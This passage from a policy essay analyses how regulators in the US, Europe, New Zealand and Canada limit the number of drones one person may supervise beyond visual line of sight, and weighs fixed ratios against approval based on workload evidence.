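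*The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM*, an industry commentary from Autonomy Global, differs from these accounts of the proposal. It claims that the draft lets one person oversee a fleet in some situations but requires one person per drone in others, including under some permits. But Nilsson's summary gives a single standard for all coordinators, and the reported permit caps would make little sense if every drone needed its own coordinator. The claim is a reason to read the final wording closely, but it is weak evidence that the FAA intends to require one person per drone.

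### Controls, qualifications and reports

Under the proposal, coordinators would give high-level commands through the drone's automation. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm that reviewed the public comments, reports that companies objected because this would rule out manual control.

Manual control is a doubtful safeguard for someone supervising a fleet, because steering one drone takes continuous attention and leaves the others unwatched. The case for manual control is stronger for a police or inspection pilot with a single drone, who can give it full attention and may need to fly close to a building in a way that no prepared command allows. A rule could treat fleet supervisors and single-drone pilots differently.

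According to DroneXL (2025), Pilot Institute raised another objection in its comments, comparing flight coordinators with aircraft dispatchers, who plan and follow airline flights from the ground. Dispatchers need a certificate and 200 hours of training at approved facilities, while Part 108 includes no standard test for coordinators.

Pilot Institute sells training, so it would benefit from a testing requirement, but the comparison is still somewhat persuasive. A common test could require every coordinator to handle two simultaneous faults before their first shift, whereas companies that train their own staff can decide how hard the training is. Two hundred hours may be excessive for someone who chooses among four commands, and a certificate would not show that the person could manage 30 drones as well as ten.

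The proposal would also require companies to report unplanned and precautionary landings, security breaches, failures of data services and damage above $500 (Roberson, Inman and Yepez, 2025, *Drone Beyond Line of Sight Proposed Rule*).

Reports of unplanned landings could reveal sudden increases in coordinators' workload. If six drones landed within three minutes, and the reports named the coordinator responsible for each, the FAA could see how many one person had to deal with at once. But if a coordinator ignores a traffic alert and the aeroplane happens to pass safely, there is no unplanned landing or damage, so the most useful warning that coordinators are supervising too many aircraft could go unreported.

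Pilot Institute criticised the reporting rules for a different reason, arguing that they were based on how much a company flies rather than how risky its flights are. It suggested adding voluntary reports modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots and controllers report mistakes confidentially. A coordinator could then report noticing an alert too late. Voluntary reports would not show how often coordinators miss alerts, since nobody knows how many lapses go unreported, but they might reveal a confusing display before it contributed to an accident.

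### Where the rule stands

AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported that the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs had been reviewing the final rule since 10 July 2026. Congress had given the FAA 16 months from the proposal to issue the final rule, which set a deadline of 7 December. The agency had missed the deadline for the proposal by almost a year.

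The final text may differ from the proposal, though the most visible arguments since the proposal have been about other air traffic. In January 2026, the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* notice reopened the comment period, but only for questions about right of way and the devices that make aircraft electronically visible.

Under the proposal, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position would in some circumstances have to give way to drones, with exceptions near airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. Coordinators might then get fewer traffic alerts, because the other pilot would have to avoid the collision. But a pilot in a light aeroplane has little chance of spotting a small drone in time, so fewer alerts would not necessarily mean less danger.

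### The European risk assessment

European authorities usually approve these operations through the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, developed it, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency adopted it. An applicant works through it roughly as follows:

1. Describe the operation, including the aircraft, the route and the crew.
2. Estimate the risk to people on the ground, then the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft.
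3. Combine the two into one of six levels, which set how reliable the operation has to be.
4. Meet a list of safety objectives, with stronger proof at higher levels.

The number of aircraft per person has to reflect the workload the company expects, including contingencies. This requirement fits the research better than one based only on the number of aircraft. For example, an assessor who asked about the airspace closure described earlier would find the two late reroutes, which don't show up in an hourly average.

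One safety objective requires that the displays and controls not confuse the crew, tire them unreasonably or lead them into errors. At the lower levels, a company can support its claim by inspecting or analysing the design. At the middle levels it needs demonstrations or simulations, and at the highest level an outside body must witness the evaluation. Another objective covers fitness for duty, and from the middle levels up the company must define adequate duty and rest times.

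For operations with a medium risk of meeting crewed aircraft, SORA also requires the company to assess whether its tools let the pilot decide what to do within five seconds of an indication of traffic. The delay between the pilot's command and the aircraft's response should not exceed three seconds.

Five seconds is little time for someone supervising several aircraft. In NASA's detect-and-avoid test, pilots with five drones took longer than that, on average, to make an initial response. They had more time to act than many small-drone operators do, so they may have been less hurried, and an initial response is not quite a decision. Still, a company could meet the criterion when a pilot supervises one drone but fail it when the same pilot supervises five. The assessment therefore helps set a ratio of aircraft to pilots only if the company does it at the ratio it proposes.

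In July 2025, a speaker from Eurocontrol, the organisation that coordinates European air traffic management, said one person typically supervises four aircraft, and ten at some operators. These figures describe practice, not limits. They are far below the 76 drones in the Wing study. The gap does not show that European supervisors are less capable, because the operations differ and authorities may have approved what companies asked for without testing whether more would be safe.

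### Ceilings in New Zealand and Canada

New Zealand limits one person to three aircraft in agricultural work. A low limit is easier to justify in this work than in parcel delivery. Spraying drones fly close to the ground and return often for batteries and chemicals, so each one probably creates its own stream of tasks for the operator, which is the situation the fan-out formula describes.

Canada's newer rules, fully in force since November 2025, allow routine flights beyond visual line of sight away from populated areas and controlled airspace. The pilot needs a new type of certificate and must work under a certified operator. Canada's drone regulations also require a special flight operations certificate to fly more than five drones at once from a single control station.

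Transport Canada, the regulator, therefore requires a separate review of numbers only for more than five drones. This threshold saves effort on small operations and still allows large ones. But five drones may be too many to allow without a review if each needs its own radio calls. In the university's wildfire simulation, pilots with four drones struggled when two crewed aircraft arrived at once.

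### What companies have to demonstrate

Alert fatigue, slow responses and bursts of simultaneous failures can each defeat a supervisor, but no regime here sets a numerical test for all of them:

| Regime | Alert rates | Response times | Simultaneous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Part 107 waiver | No set figure | No set figure | Part of the applicant's general safety case |
| US Part 135 with exemptions | Depends on the application | Depends on the application | Depends on the application |
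| Proposed Part 108, as Nilsson summarises it | Left to approved standards | Left to approved standards | "Emergency conditions" count, but the duty does not say how many at once |
| SORA | No set figure, but displays must not confuse or unduly tire the crew | Five seconds to decide, at medium air risk | Contingencies count towards workload |
| New Zealand's agricultural ceiling | Not part of the limit | Not part of the limit | Not part of the limit |
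| Canada's five-drone threshold | Not part of the threshold | Not part of the threshold | Not part of the threshold |

The requirements are most precise about response time, probably because engineers can calculate how long an aircraft takes to reach a drone, and least precise about alert rates. UPS Flight Forward's assurance about "minimal false tracks" does address alert rates, but it gives no number.

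A regulator could close this gap without a new test. It could ask the company for the number of alerts per supervisor hour at the proposed ratio of aircraft to supervisors, the share that need action, and the share that get a correct action in time. For simultaneous failures, it could ask the company to simulate losing the link to a supervisor's whole fleet and count how many aircraft get the help they need before their deadlines.

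### Fixed ratios or approval on evidence

Supporters of a fixed ratio can point out that it is easy to enforce. An inspector who finds one person watching six drones under a limit of five can see the violation without a workload model. The limit applies equally to every company, and managers cannot raise it in a busy month because the logs look good. It is also cautious where there is little evidence, and there is very little on rare overlapping emergencies.

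A fixed limit on aircraft per supervisor is hard to set because workload depends on the operation. One supervisor may manage 30 delivery drones comfortably in quiet airspace and be overloaded by three air taxis on approach. A limit of three would make the delivery service uneconomic without making it noticeably safer, and would still allow one person to supervise the three air taxis. A fixed limit also gives a company no reason to reduce false alerts, since doing so would not let it assign more aircraft to each supervisor.

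Evidence-based approval can account for these differences, but the regulator depends on data from a company that wants a particular answer. The company chooses which supervisors to test and which failures to simulate. Conditions may also change after approval. A software update that lowers an alert threshold could double the number of alerts while the authorised ratio stays the same.

The evidence may take a long time to collect, too. Suppose a regulator starts everyone at 1:5 and allows 1:10 once a company has shown, with 95% confidence, that supervisors miss no more than 1% of real dangers. That takes 299 dangers in a row with no misses. At the earlier rate of one real danger per 1,000 flight hours, it takes 299,000 flight hours:

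| Company | Drones in the air | Time needed, flying 12 hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 supervisors with five drones each | 500 | About 50 days |
| Two supervisors with five drones each | 10 | Nearly seven years |

A strict demand for evidence would therefore favour the largest companies. Smaller ones could pool their records if they used the same aircraft, displays and procedures. They could also count responses to minor alerts. Simulators could supply more events, although people respond better when they know they are being tested. Even the large company's result would show only that supervisors respond reliably with five drones each, and the regulator would still have to judge whether the same people could manage ten.

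The best compromise is probably a low starting limit on aircraft per operator that a company can raise in steps, with a simulator test of simultaneous failures before each step and a review of real alerts after it. The approval should name the conditions it covers, such as the airspace, the weather and the version of the alert software, and should lapse when they change. A company would then have to prove its case again after a major update, but that is less of a burden than a permanent limit of three. This approach also gives the regulator a reason to check the logs while an increase is still easy to reverse.
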